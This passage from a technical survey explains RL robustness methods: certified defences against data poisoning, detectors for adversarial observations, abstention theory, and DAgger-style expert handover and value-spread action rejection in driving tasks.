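| Vote in the current state | 10.95; 16.78 | 60.25; 2.07 | 29.05; 7.16 |
| Vote over 4 states | 11.65; 17.16 | 14.95; 1.92 | 13.43; 6.27 |
| Flexible window of up to 5 states | 11.90; 16.88 | 45.00; 1.55 | 22.51; 6.32 |
| One policy trained on all the data | 12.00; none | 97.60; none | 28.90; none |

Splitting the data reduced reward only slightly in Freeway and Highway. In Breakout the single policy scored higher on average, but its standard deviation was 117, so it is unclear how much splitting reduced reward there.

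Voting over time helped slightly in Freeway, where the right action is nearly always to go forward, but did badly in the other two environments. The Highway car changed its action at 56% of steps with the current-state vote and at 26% with the four-state window. The car has to react to traffic, so an action that was right three steps ago may be wrong now.

An average K of 2.07 in Breakout corresponds to a lead of only four or five votes in 50. A rule that abstained on narrow margins would almost always abstain here, yet the policy plays reasonably well. One likely reason is that the paddle's movement often doesn't matter while the ball is far away, so disagreement among the voters does no harm then.

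The largest certified K in any state was only about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout dataset.

### From single actions to total reward

A stable action in most states does not guarantee a good episode, since one changed action can lead the agent to different states. Wu and colleagues therefore also compute a lower bound on the total reward. For a given number of changes K, they work out which actions an attacker could cause to win the vote in each state. With the 30/15/5 split, only the original winner is possible up to K = 7. The runner-up becomes possible at 8 and the third action at 13, when the vote could become 17/15/18.

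Their search starts from the initial state and follows every possible action there and in each state it reaches. The lowest total reward on any branch is the bound. Unlike the certificate for a single action, this bound accounts for what happens after the agent is pushed off its usual path.

The search works only if the starting state is fixed and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The researchers stopped after 400 steps in Freeway, when the unpoisoned policy had earned only 4 points, and after 75 steps in Breakout, when it had earned only 2. In Highway they could cover the full 30-step episode. The bound for Freeway held up under more poisoning than the bounds for the other two environments, and voting over time improved the bound only in Freeway.

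Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both restrictions with a different kind of vote. Their 50 policies can all learn from the same data, so a bad trajectory may reach all of them, but random noise in every training update limits how much it can affect each one. This technique comes from differential privacy, which uses it to hide individual records.

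In its simplest form, the guarantee is that a given amount of poisoning can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor f. Suppose a trained policy picks the top action with probability 0.6 and the runner-up with probability 0.3. After poisoning, the top action's probability is at least 0.6/f and the runner-up's is at most 0.3f, so the top action stays ahead as long as f is below √2 (about 1.41). The vote is used to estimate the two probabilities, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

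On Freeway, Liu and colleagues certified an average of 58.7 trajectories per state, compared with 10.1 for COPA's current-state vote at about the same reward. On Breakout the gain was small, 7.6 compared with 6.6. More noise raised the Freeway figure to 102.4, but the reward at that noise level was 16.0, compared with 20.1 without noise.

They also report that their method keeps at least half of the expected reward on Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of that gap comes from the difference in dataset size. Their dataset had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories, while COPA's had 121,892, so 0.008% is about 10. Tolerating seven times as many poisoned trajectories is still a clear improvement, but it is much smaller than the 900-fold difference between the percentages.

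### What a stable vote does not prove

These certificates show that the action is stable, not that it is right. If all 50 policies always pressed the same button, the vote would be unanimous in every state and K would be at its maximum. The Breakout results come close to showing this in practice, since voting over four states cut the reward to a quarter of its former level but barely changed the average K.

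The formula still holds in an unfamiliar state, but it covers only changes to the training data, not the risk that the policies are wrong because the state is new to them. Suppose no trajectory contains an icy road, and all 50 policies brake hard when they meet one. The certificate would guarantee that adding or deleting any 24 trajectories could not have changed this decision. Policies trained on separate data might disagree more often in such a state than dropout samples from one network would, but all 50 parts come from the same collection and lack the same situations.

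COPA never abstains, but a designer could sensibly use its certificate to add a fallback for states where K is lower than the plausible number of bad trajectories. In Breakout, though, suspecting even three bad trajectories would trigger the fallback in a large share of states.

### Manipulated observations

COPA's proof also doesn't cover an attacker who alters what the agent sees while the agent is running. A single altered frame goes to all 50 voters and could change every vote. A defence against this attack has to compare the frame with something the attacker hasn't touched.

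An early attempt used the agent's own past. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a second network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy then processes both the observed frame x and the predicted frame x̂, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities:

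D = Σₐ |π(a | x̂) − π(a | x)|

D is action spread with two samples, and it ranges from 0 to 2. If the probabilities of three actions are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the observed frame and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for the predicted one, D is 1.4. When D exceeds a threshold, the agent discards the observed frame and applies the same policy to the predicted one.

The researchers trained DQN agents on five Atari games and a prediction network on a million frames of each game. They attacked half of all frames, using three standard methods that change each pixel by at most 0.003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. They counted only the attacks that changed the agent's action.

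The detector did better than three alternatives that use one frame at a time. One was Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes per frame, so in this comparison the spread across dropout samples was a weaker sign of an attack than disagreement with a prediction. When the agent used the predicted frame after each alarm, it also kept much of its reward while the attacker altered a large share of the frames. It did much worse when it took a random action instead.

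How well this works depends on the accuracy of the prediction. Lin, Liu and colleagues used Pong to compare versions of the prediction network saved at different stages of its training, and the more accurate ones detected attacks better. They expect the method to suit games and controlled indoor robotics, where prediction is feasible. Under distribution shift, a poor prediction could raise a false alarm on a genuine frame, and the agent would then act on that prediction.

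All these tests assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector. An attacker who did know would try to make both sets of probabilities agree on the wrong action. Lin, Liu and colleagues discussed doing this by altering earlier frames so that the prediction is wrong too, or by designing the alterations against both networks together. They argued that the first method would require altering more frames, making the attack easier to notice, and that nobody had yet shown the second to be possible. They called defence against informed attackers an open problem.

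Later work found that the frame-prediction defence can fail even against an attack that was not designed to evade it. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, computed one fixed pattern in advance and added it to every frame. They report that the defence could restore performance under older attacks but not under this one. A plausible explanation is that the pattern is also in the frames the network uses to make its prediction, so the predicted and observed frames are no longer independent. They propose another detector, based on shifts in the action distribution, and say that it catches all attacks on such policies known at the time.

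Knowing the defence does not always help an attacker much. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tests a system that detects and cleans abnormal observations. When the attacker had access to both parts, the agent's reward fell in some cases and rose in others. The paper's explanation is that fooling the policy and the detector together is harder than fooling the policy alone, and that the detector's randomness also hinders the attack. A better attacker might still succeed, whereas COPA's bound holds for every attacker who stays within K changes.

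### Learning when to abstain from a single decision

Unlike these two approaches, the theory in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) determines when a policy should abstain because it has too little data. It covers single decisions, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. The policy takes the patient's characteristics and outputs 1 for treatment, 0 for no treatment or * for abstaining. It learns from past cases, each of which shows only the outcome of the option taken.

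If Y(1) and Y(0) are a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward for abstaining is

(Y(1) + Y(0))/2 + p

The first part is the average reward from a coin toss, and p is a small fixed bonus that represents a fallback, such as a doctor, who does somewhat better than chance.

If τ is the expected effect of treatment on a certain kind of patient, choosing the better option beats a coin toss by |τ|/2, so abstaining is better when |τ| < 2p. With a bonus of p = 0.05, a policy based on the true effects would abstain wherever treatment changed the expected outcome by less than 0.10 in either direction. This resembles the cost rule for single decisions, except that the loss from a wrong choice varies between patients.

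In practice the effects are unknown, and the algorithm never estimates them. It starts with a class of allowed policies, for instance all decision trees with three levels, and proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the data in half and finds the policy with the highest estimated value on the first half. To make up for the missing outcomes, it gives more weight to patients who received an option that was unlikely for them.
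2. It collects every policy in the class whose estimated value is so close to the best one's that chance could explain the gap. The more often a policy's choices differ from the best one's, the larger the gap it allows.
3. It turns each of these near-optimal policies into an abstaining policy, which follows the best policy where the two agree and abstains where they disagree.
4. It uses the second half of the data to pick the abstaining policy with the highest value, including the bonus.

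The final policy abstains where the best policy and one chosen near-optimal rival differ; it does not use a vote among the near-optimal policies. It may never abstain, because the best policy is itself on the list of rivals, so it could be the one chosen.

An ensemble contains only the policies that a few training runs happened to produce, while the algorithm considers every policy in the class that the data cannot rule out. If all of these policies agree about a patient, the data determine the choice, at least among policies of that class. However, considering all of them takes a lot of computation. Sawarni and colleagues say that an efficient version is an open problem even for decision trees, and nobody could list all the near-optimal settings of a deep network.

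### The regret bound and its limits

Regret is the gap in value between the best policy in the class, which never abstains, and the policy that the algorithm returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, it is at most

(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p n κ²)

Here n is the number of past cases, and κ is the smallest probability any patient had of receiving either option. The VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the class is, is the largest number of patients for whom the class contains every possible combination of choices.

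Ignoring the logarithm, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Without a bonus, when a coin toss replaces each abstention, the proven rate is only 1/√n, so a hundred times more data reduces the bound by a factor of about 10 instead of 100. Without further assumptions, 1/√n is generally the best rate any method can achieve.

The faster rate gives a tighter bound only when there is a lot of data. Suppose d = 10, κ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, with the unknown constants set to 1. With 10,000 cases, the fast bound is 0.58 and the slow one is 0.17. With a million cases, they are 0.009 and 0.022. A smaller bonus increases the amount of data needed, because halving p doubles the fast bound.

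The result also depends on the doctor being better than a coin toss, because the abstaining policy gets a bonus of p each time it hands over a decision, while the policy it is compared with gets none. If the doctor is no better than a coin toss, the guarantee is only the slow rate.

Sawarni and colleagues also tried the method with an existing policy as the fallback. The new policy replaced the old one only if a test on separate data showed an improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the share of wrong replacements stayed at or below the intended 5%. With 1,000 cases or more, the method found improvements more often than its competitors. With 500 or fewer, applying the same test to the policy with the highest estimated value, without any abstention, worked better.

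One result covers distribution shift, where outcomes may have changed by up to α on average since the data were collected. A policy that commits to one option can lose the full α, while a coin toss loses only half, because part of the change affects the option not taken. The best policy for the worst case then maximises the abstention reward with p = α/2.

This covers familiar patients who now respond differently, but not new kinds of patients. Two policies that differ only on patients absent from the data have the same estimated value, so both count as near-optimal, and their disagreement shows where data is missing. But abstaining on absent patients doesn't increase the estimated value in step 4, so the algorithm doesn't favor a policy that abstains on them.

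The theory also assumes two options, a single step, and independent cases, so the bound does not cover an agent that abstains mid-episode.

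## Imitation learning: handing control to an expert when sampled actions vary

In imitation learning, a policy learns from an expert's actions instead of from rewards. The expert may be a person or a program, and the learning policy is called the novice. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. The expert can also take over while the novice is still learning, and several methods use action spread to decide which should act.

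### Why a copied policy drifts

Behavioural cloning trains a policy only on states the expert reached. Suppose a cloned driving policy makes a mistake in 1% of those states. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A mistake can put the car in a position the expert never faced, where further mistakes are more likely and each one takes the car further from the recorded states. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing car that spins out. If the expert drivers in the recordings never spin, the policy has no example of how to recover.

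Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds:

1. Train the novice on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the novice and the expert together. At each step the expert acts with probability β, and otherwise the novice acts.
3. Record what the expert would do in every state along the way, including those where the novice acted.
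4. Add these records to the data, retrain the novice, lower β and go back to step 2.

The data then include states that the novice reaches through its own mistakes, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them. The first tests used the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

The coin toss in step 2 doesn't depend on what the novice is about to do. If β starts at 1 and falls by 37% each round, the novice controls 99% of steps after ten rounds, however dangerous its actions are. Dangerous actions matter little in a video game, but they could break a real robot.

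### Comparing the novice with the expert

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger lets the novice act only if its action is within a distance τ of the expert's. To save the expert's time, Zhang and Cho trained a classifier to predict whether the two actions would be that close. Later researchers often compute the actual distance instead. Here, "distance rule" refers to that later version.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, argue that no single τ suits every state. A car in the middle of an empty road can safely deviate much further from the expert's steering than a car next to a wall. They wanted a stricter test in dangerous states, but could not calculate which states were dangerous without a model of the environment. They used action spread as a substitute, assuming that experts avoid danger and that unfamiliar states are therefore more likely to be dangerous.

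DropoutDAgger runs the novice's network N times with dropout on and calculates the fraction of sampled actions that fall within τ of the expert's action. If that fraction is at least p, the system executes the average of the samples. Otherwise, the expert acts. With p = 0.6 and N = 10, at least six samples have to be within τ of the expert's action.

The researchers tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with τ = 0.3, p = 0.6 and a dropout rate of 0.05. They measured safety by the combined reward of novice and expert during training. DropoutDAgger kept this reward at the expert's level, even when they added noise to the novice's observations, while DAgger's coin toss and the distance rule both lowered it. In a second task, a simulated car had to leave a room 100 metres wide through a 20-metre exit. The expert program had the car's exact position, while the novice had only 100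 noisy distance readings. Both DropoutDAgger and the distance rule were safe in this task, but the novice learned less under the distance rule.

The reported results cover only one setting of the distance rule, τ = 0.6. A smaller τ might have made it just as safe on HalfCheetah, so the results do not show that spread accounted for the difference in safety.

### Two conditions for the novice

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with an ensemble and separated distance from spread. If K networks recommend actions a₁ to a_K with average ā, and the expert recommends a_E, the novice may act only if both of these hold:

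‖ā − a_E‖² ≤ τ

σ² = (1/K) Σₖ ‖aₖ − ā‖² ≤ χ

The first condition requires the average action to be close to the expert's. The second requires the networks' actions to be close to one another, which for a single action component means that their standard deviation is at most √χ.

Suppose five networks steer a car by −0.5, −0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and the expert steers by 0. The networks' average is 0.1, so its squared distance from the expert's action is 0.01. Their variance is (0.36 + 0.16 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.24 (a standard deviation of 0.49). With τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05, one of the settings that Menda and colleagues tried, the average is close enough to the expert's action to meet the first condition, but the spread is too large to meet the second, so the expert acts.

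Handing control to the expert makes sense here even though the average action was almost the same as the expert's, because the networks reached that average by chance and may be far off one step later. If all five had instead steered by 0.9, the variance would be 0 and the squared distance 0.81, so only the first condition would stop the novice.

### What the first experiments found

Menda and colleagues compared the spread rule and the distance rule on an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to balance upright. The pendulum's state is just an angle and a speed, so they could map the states in which each rule let the novice act. They gave both rules the same total area on this map. The spread rule's area lay around the states that the expert had already labelled. Much of the distance rule's area was scattered across states where novice and expert happened to agree, some of them dangerous.

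They then fixed the thresholds in advance and ran the training 30 times, with six rounds per run. A run counted as a failure if the pendulum reached a state from which the expert could not rebalance it. The spread rule had no failures, while the distance rule had some at both thresholds they tried. The spread rule let the novice act in a much smaller part of the map, yet the novice learned faster, probably because it could carry the pendulum to the edge of the familiar region, where the expert took over and supplied examples from just beyond it.

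The HalfCheetah experiment used five networks and tested each rule at five thresholds, with 100 repetitions per setting. This makes the comparison fairer than the one for DropoutDAgger. For the same loss of combined reward during training, the spread rule produced a better novice than the distance rule. Using both rules together always gave the highest combined reward, because the novice acted less often, but it produced a slightly better novice than the spread rule alone at only one setting.

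Both tasks suited the method because the novice met unfamiliar states only by drifting from the expert's path, and the physics never changed. When Bykovets and colleagues changed the physics of HalfCheetah, their dropout samples varied less than before, so a rule based on their spread would have been more likely to leave the novice in control.

### Handover in training and in deployment

The distance condition needs the expert's action at every step. When the networks disagree, the expert takes over and has to supply an action, so skipping the comparison of actions doesn't save the queries that Menda and colleagues suggest it does.

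This takes little effort when the expert is a program. Biré and colleagues point out that a human expert would have to keep steering a car that responds only some of the time, and would spend much of the session on stretches that the novice already handles well. The distance condition is useless after training, because if the expert's action were available at every step, the system could simply execute it.

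A request for help is also more useful in training than in deployment. In training, the expert's answer becomes a new example, so even an unnecessary request may improve the novice. A deployed policy is usually fixed, as in later experiments on CoinRun, so the answer helps only with the current decision. Missed requests are more serious in deployment because the system lacks the distance check that, in training, can catch a mistake all the networks agree on.

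*DADAgger*, by Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023), uses spread alone to choose which states the expert labels. The novice keeps control throughout each run. Afterwards, the method computes the variance of M dropout samples in every visited state and sends only the share α with the highest variance to the expert. Because it ranks the states, it always selects some, even if the samples agree nearly everywhere. A deployed system can't wait until the end of the run to decide, so it would need a threshold instead.

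The researchers ran each setting five times in a car racing game. When the expert labelled 20% of the states, every DADAgger run produced a successful lap, compared with two of the five runs that chose states at random. At 40%, random choice also succeeded every time. The results at 10% are unclear because the paper's text and table conflict. Random choice always failed according to the text, but in the table it succeeded 40% of the time and DADAgger with 10 samples never did. On HalfCheetah, labelling 10% of the states gave about the same reward as labelling all of them, though neither matched the expert.

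Haridas and colleagues occasionally saw the dropout samples agree on a wrong action. The method then skips the state, so the novice learns nothing about it and repeats the mistake in the next round. When they started with no recordings, 30 of the 50 rounds failed in similar ways, which led them to suspect that this had happened. The final dataset had only 746 examples but was still good enough to train a successful policy.

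### Familiar states that are still dangerous

*EnsembleDAgger* acknowledges that its method treats familiar states as safe. This assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger every time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that brings a spoon to a person's mouth. The recordings may contain this movement many times, so the networks agree closely. An error of a centimetre matters far more near the mouth than in mid-air, but action spread does not measure how precise the action needs to be.

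ThriftyDAgger therefore uses two scores. Novelty is the variance of the actions from five networks, averaged over the action's components. Each network trains on a different random sample of the expert's data. The second score is

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. A separate network learns Q from past steps. Its target is 1 if the state is a goal state, and otherwise 0.9999 times its own estimate for the next state. An estimated 60% chance of success gives a risk of 0.4.

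The robot asks for help if either score exceeds its threshold. The novelty score is needed because the risk estimate also comes from a trained network and is unreliable far from its training data. Neither score requires the human's action, so the robot can also use this rule in deployment. While the human has control, the robot compares its own action with the human's, and it takes over again once the two are close and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth.

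The user sets a budget for the share of steps that trigger a switch, instead of setting the thresholds. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its score across states the robot has visited. Because novelty and risk can each trigger switches at about 1% of steps, the total can be about twice the budget. In the main test, novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

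In that test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues started most methods with 30 human demonstrations, then gave each 10,000 steps of practice with help available. Behavioural cloning instead had 45 demonstrations and no practice. The comparison includes LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that uses two thresholds to reduce switching, and HG-DAgger, in which the human watches and decides when to step in.

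| Method | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 | Human actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24 | none | 4,004 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 4,227 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 3,683 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 4,392 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49 | 12 | 5,242 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49 | 18 | 3,623 |
| ThriftyDAgger, both | 73 | 20 | 6,840 |

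In the two middle columns, successes without help show how well a rule chose situations to learn from, and successes with help show how well it detects trouble in deployment. Using both scores raised the success rate without help from 49% to 73%, but some of the gain may come from extra training data. After the demonstrations, that version received 4,153 human actions, compared with 936 for novelty alone and 2,555 for risk alone.

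In deployment, most of the benefit of expert help came from the novelty score, which measures spread. The two versions with a single score were equally good without help, but with help the novelty version succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts and the risk version in 12. The version with both scores succeeded in all 20, but its lead over the novelty version could be chance, and its policy was already better without help. The case for using the risk score in deployment therefore rests more on the argument about bottlenecks than on these results.

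A physical surgical robot trained with ThriftyDAgger also learned to thread a cable around four pegs from camera images. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help, compared with 10 and 15 for HG-DAgger. In a study with 10 volunteers who each supervised three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger averaged 9.2 completed tasks with 7.9 interventions, while LazyDAgger averaged 5.1 with 10.0.

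### Blending actions instead of switching

Sudden handovers can themselves be dangerous if a robot has to keep its balance. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, replaces the switch with a compromise between the expert's action and those of an ensemble. For each action component, the executed value c minimises

Σₖ wₖ |aₖ − c|^p

where the sum includes the expert. The weights wₖ favour confident networks, and the expert's weight rises when the networks' actions scatter widely around the expert's. With equal weights, p = 1 gives the median, p = 2 the mean, and a very large p the midpoint between the extremes. If four networks recommend 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the expert recommends 1.0, these are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.55. The method chooses p from the shape of the distribution. A compromise can still be worse than any of the actions it combines.

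CubeDAgger makes two other changes to EnsembleDAgger. It adds a term to the training objective that keeps the networks' actions within a set distance of the expert's on the recorded states, so that the spread threshold is easier to choose. It also adds slowly varying noise to the novice's actions, so that the robot explores more states without shaking.

Kobayashi's simulations show how sensitive EnsembleDAgger is to its thresholds. In three tasks, when the limit on the distance between the novice's and expert's actions was 1, the novice often acted badly and the reward during training fell sharply. With a limit of 0.1, the expert acted most of the time, and the resulting policy was less robust to random disturbances. CubeDAgger kept more of the reward than EnsembleDAgger with a limit of 1, and its policies were at least as robust.

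CubeDAgger also did better than EnsembleDAgger in a test on a real four-legged robot, which had to scoop up three balls with a net while a human expert steered. With EnsembleDAgger, the novice took control too early, and the human made exaggerated movements to regain it, which led to collisions. After 30 minutes of training, CubeDAgger's policy scooped up all three balls in each of three trials, while EnsembleDAgger's policy failed to do so in its single trial. In repeated tests, the CubeDAgger policies collected all three balls in 8 of 15 attempts.

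CubeDAgger still needs the expert's action at every step of training. In deployment it combines the networks' actions without the expert and never abstains. Kobayashi did not test whether the networks still disagree in unfamiliar states after training with the added term.

### Judging the state instead of the actions

*TubeDAgger*, by Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), uses the current state instead of sampled actions to decide when the expert takes control. Before training, it uses recorded expert runs to calculate a region of likely states for each moment of the task. Together these regions form a tube through time. The expert takes over when the state is too far from the centre of the tube and hands back control when the state is well inside. The tube took between ten minutes and three hours to compute, but the novice then needs only one network.

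The researchers compared TubeDAgger with EnsembleDAgger on four simulated tasks. Rewards are medians over five runs with the best settings, and the researchers counted handovers until the novice could solve the task alone. Each cell lists EnsembleDAgger's figure first, then TubeDAgger's.

| Task | Reward | Handovers, main results | Handovers, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 8,066 → 7,740 | 219.8 → 186.5 | 235 → 10 |
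| HalfCheetah | 10,790 → 9,135 | 109.2 → 84.0 | 66 → 30.5 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 8,666 → 9,360 | 0 → 0 | 188 → 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 → 1,000 | 283.6 → 31.6 | 155 → 0 |

Lemmel and colleagues conclude that TubeDAgger needs fewer handovers for the same reward, but its reward was 15% lower on HalfCheetah and 4% lower on Ant. The size of the reduction in handovers is also uncertain, because on Ant it is 15% in the main results and 96% in the appendix, with no explanation for the difference.

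EnsembleDAgger used five times as many parameters in this comparison, which may explain some of its higher reward. Kobayashi reduced the number of parameters in an ensemble by giving ten policies shared hidden layers and separate outputs, but networks that share most of their weights may also make more of the same mistakes.

TubeDAgger also has thresholds, expressed as fractions of the tube's radius. On the double pendulum, three of the four settings gave nearly the same reward, about 9,080, but the loosest gave 5,577. On HalfCheetah, the reward fell from 7,338 at the strictest setting to −340 at the loosest. LazyDAgger's reward on the double pendulum varied even more, from 8,953 to 268, but over a much wider range of thresholds. The researchers did not run the same test for EnsembleDAgger, so it is unclear whether TubeDAgger or EnsembleDAgger is less sensitive to its thresholds.

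Checking whether a state is inside the tube doesn't require an expert action, so a deployed system could use the tube to decide when to call for help, if it knows how far into the task it is. The check would also detect an unfamiliar state in which all the networks of an ensemble agreed. But it can't detect a bad action until the state has changed, so if the novice chooses a disastrous action in the middle of the tube, the expert takes over one step later at the earliest. EnsembleDAgger's distance condition would have blocked that action during training.

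## Driving and power networks: rejecting actions whose estimated values vary

A system can compare estimates of an action's value instead of comparing recommended actions. Estimates of Q(s,a) from an ensemble of value networks can vary widely even when every network recommends the same action, so their spread may give a warning in states where the spread of recommended actions gives none. This method also suits DQNs, which don't output action probabilities and so can't use nearly uniform probabilities as a warning.

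In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) applied this idea to a simulated car crossing a junction. One to four other vehicles also crossed, with preferred speeds of 8 to 12 metres per second. A quarter of them stopped at the junction, and the rest drove through whatever the car did. Four times a second, the policy chose to take the way, give way or follow one of the other vehicles. The reward was 1 for reaching the far side and −1 for a collision, with small penalties for jerky driving.

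### Ten networks and a limit for each action

The researchers trained ten value networks and made them differ in two ways. They added each new experience to each network's training data with probability 1/2, a form of resampling called bootstrapping, so that each network learned from different data. They also gave each network a fixed random part, called a prior, and added its output to that of the trained part.

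In familiar states, the trained part of each network learns to compensate for the fixed part. Suppose an action's true value is 0.8, and the fixed parts of two networks add 0.1 and −0.3. The trained parts then learn to output 0.7 and 1.1. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed parts might add −0.4 and −0.2 while the trained parts still output about 0.7 and 1.1, so the totals are about 0.3 and 0.9. The networks are therefore more likely to disagree in unfamiliar states, but they won't always do so.

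The selection rule uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean:

c(s,a) = std(Q₁(s,a), …, Q₁₀(s,a)) / mean(Q₁(s,a), …, Q₁₀(s,a))

The rule rejects every action whose coefficient exceeds a limit and chooses the remaining action with the highest mean value. If it rejects them all, the car falls back on giving way, with stronger braking than the policy's own "give way" action allows.

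Hoel and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 because, in familiar traffic, the coefficient of the chosen action averaged about 0.04 and had a 99th percentile of 0.15.

### How the rule differs from a vote

Value spread can be high when action spread is low, or the reverse. In this made-up example, four networks estimate the values of two actions in two states.

| | Values of A | Values of B | Votes, A to B | c for A | c for B |
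|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 4 to 0 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| State 2 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.82, 0.80 | 2 to 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In state 1, every network ranks A first, so a vote would be unanimous, but their estimates of A's chance of success differ widely. With rewards of 1 and −1, and ignoring delay and comfort, a value of 0.3 means a 65% chance of crossing safely and 0.9 means 95%. With a limit of 0.2, the rule bars both actions and uses the fallback. In state 2, the vote is tied, but the rule lets the policy act, which seems right because all four networks rate A and B almost equally.

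State 1 also shows a weakness in the rule. The networks' estimates of how promising the situation is differ, but each network's estimate for A is exactly 0.1 higher than its estimate for B. Barring both actions helps only if the fallback is better than A, and the value estimates can't be used to check that. At the junction, the fallback is a harder-braking version of an action that the rule has just barred. The reason for using it is the designer's knowledge that stopping before a junction is usually safe.

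### The trouble with dividing by the mean

The coefficient depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. A standard deviation of 0.02 gives a coefficient of 0.025 if the mean value is 0.8, but 0.4 if the mean is 0.05. The rule therefore accepts an action in the first state and rejects it in the second, even though the estimates vary by the same amount. At the junction this may do little harm, because a value near zero means that a collision is about as likely as a safe crossing. In a task where zero has no such meaning, the rule could reject good actions.

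If the mean is negative, the coefficient of variation is also negative and falls below any positive limit. Taken literally, the rule would then accept the action however much the networks disagreed. For example, a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 give a coefficient of −0.75. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean would prevent this, but would not help when the mean is near zero.

Adding a constant to every reward can change the coefficient of variation without changing the best policy. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 100. If the estimated values had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient falls from 0.4 to 2/105, or about 0.019.

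This may be why the limits in different studies differ so much. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) introduced the rule for highway driving with a limit of 0.02. On the highway, the policy could receive a reward of up to 1 at every step, so values could approach 100, while values at the junction could not exceed 1.

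A year later, in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, the same three researchers (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) set the limit on the variance of the values instead of on the coefficient. This removes the division, but a suitable limit depends on the size of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100.

### Tests in unfamiliar traffic

At the junction, Hoel and colleagues first tested the ensemble on 100 random episodes like those in training. A few ended in collisions without the limit, and none did with it. The sample is small, however, and a policy that crashed in 3% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 without a crash. Before one of the collisions, the coefficient rose sharply while the car failed to brake. The researchers think spread stays high in rare situations because the trained parts get few chances to compensate for the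 fixed ones.

They then gave all the other vehicles the same preferred speed and varied it from 10 to 20 metres per second. The limit prevented most of the collisions, and the share of episodes that used the fallback at least once grew with speed. They plot both rates but don't state the figures. In one episode, a vehicle approached at 20 metres per second, and crossing ahead of it had the highest estimated value. Both a single DQN and the ensemble without a limit crashed. With the limit, the coefficients of all the actions rose above 0.2 as the agent's car neared the point where it had to brake, and the fallback stopped it in time.

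The highway tests were individual examples, so they give no collision rates. Hoel and colleagues had trained the policy to drive a truck on a one-way, three-lane road. Oncoming vehicles produced coefficients of variation above 0.2, ten times the limit. When a stationary car came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, every action exceeded the limit, so the truck braked at 4 metres per second squared. At that rate it needs about 78 metres to stop from 25 metres per second. A truck controlled by a single DQN also braked, but too late to avoid hitting the car.

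Another highway example shows the advantage of judging each action separately. The truck had reason to overtake a slow vehicle ahead, but a car was approaching from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The coefficient was above 0.025 for changing lanes but only about 0.015 for staying in lane and slowing gently. The rule therefore barred the lane change, and the truck waited until the car had passed. A rule that only accepted or rejected the policy's first choice would have made the truck brake hard.

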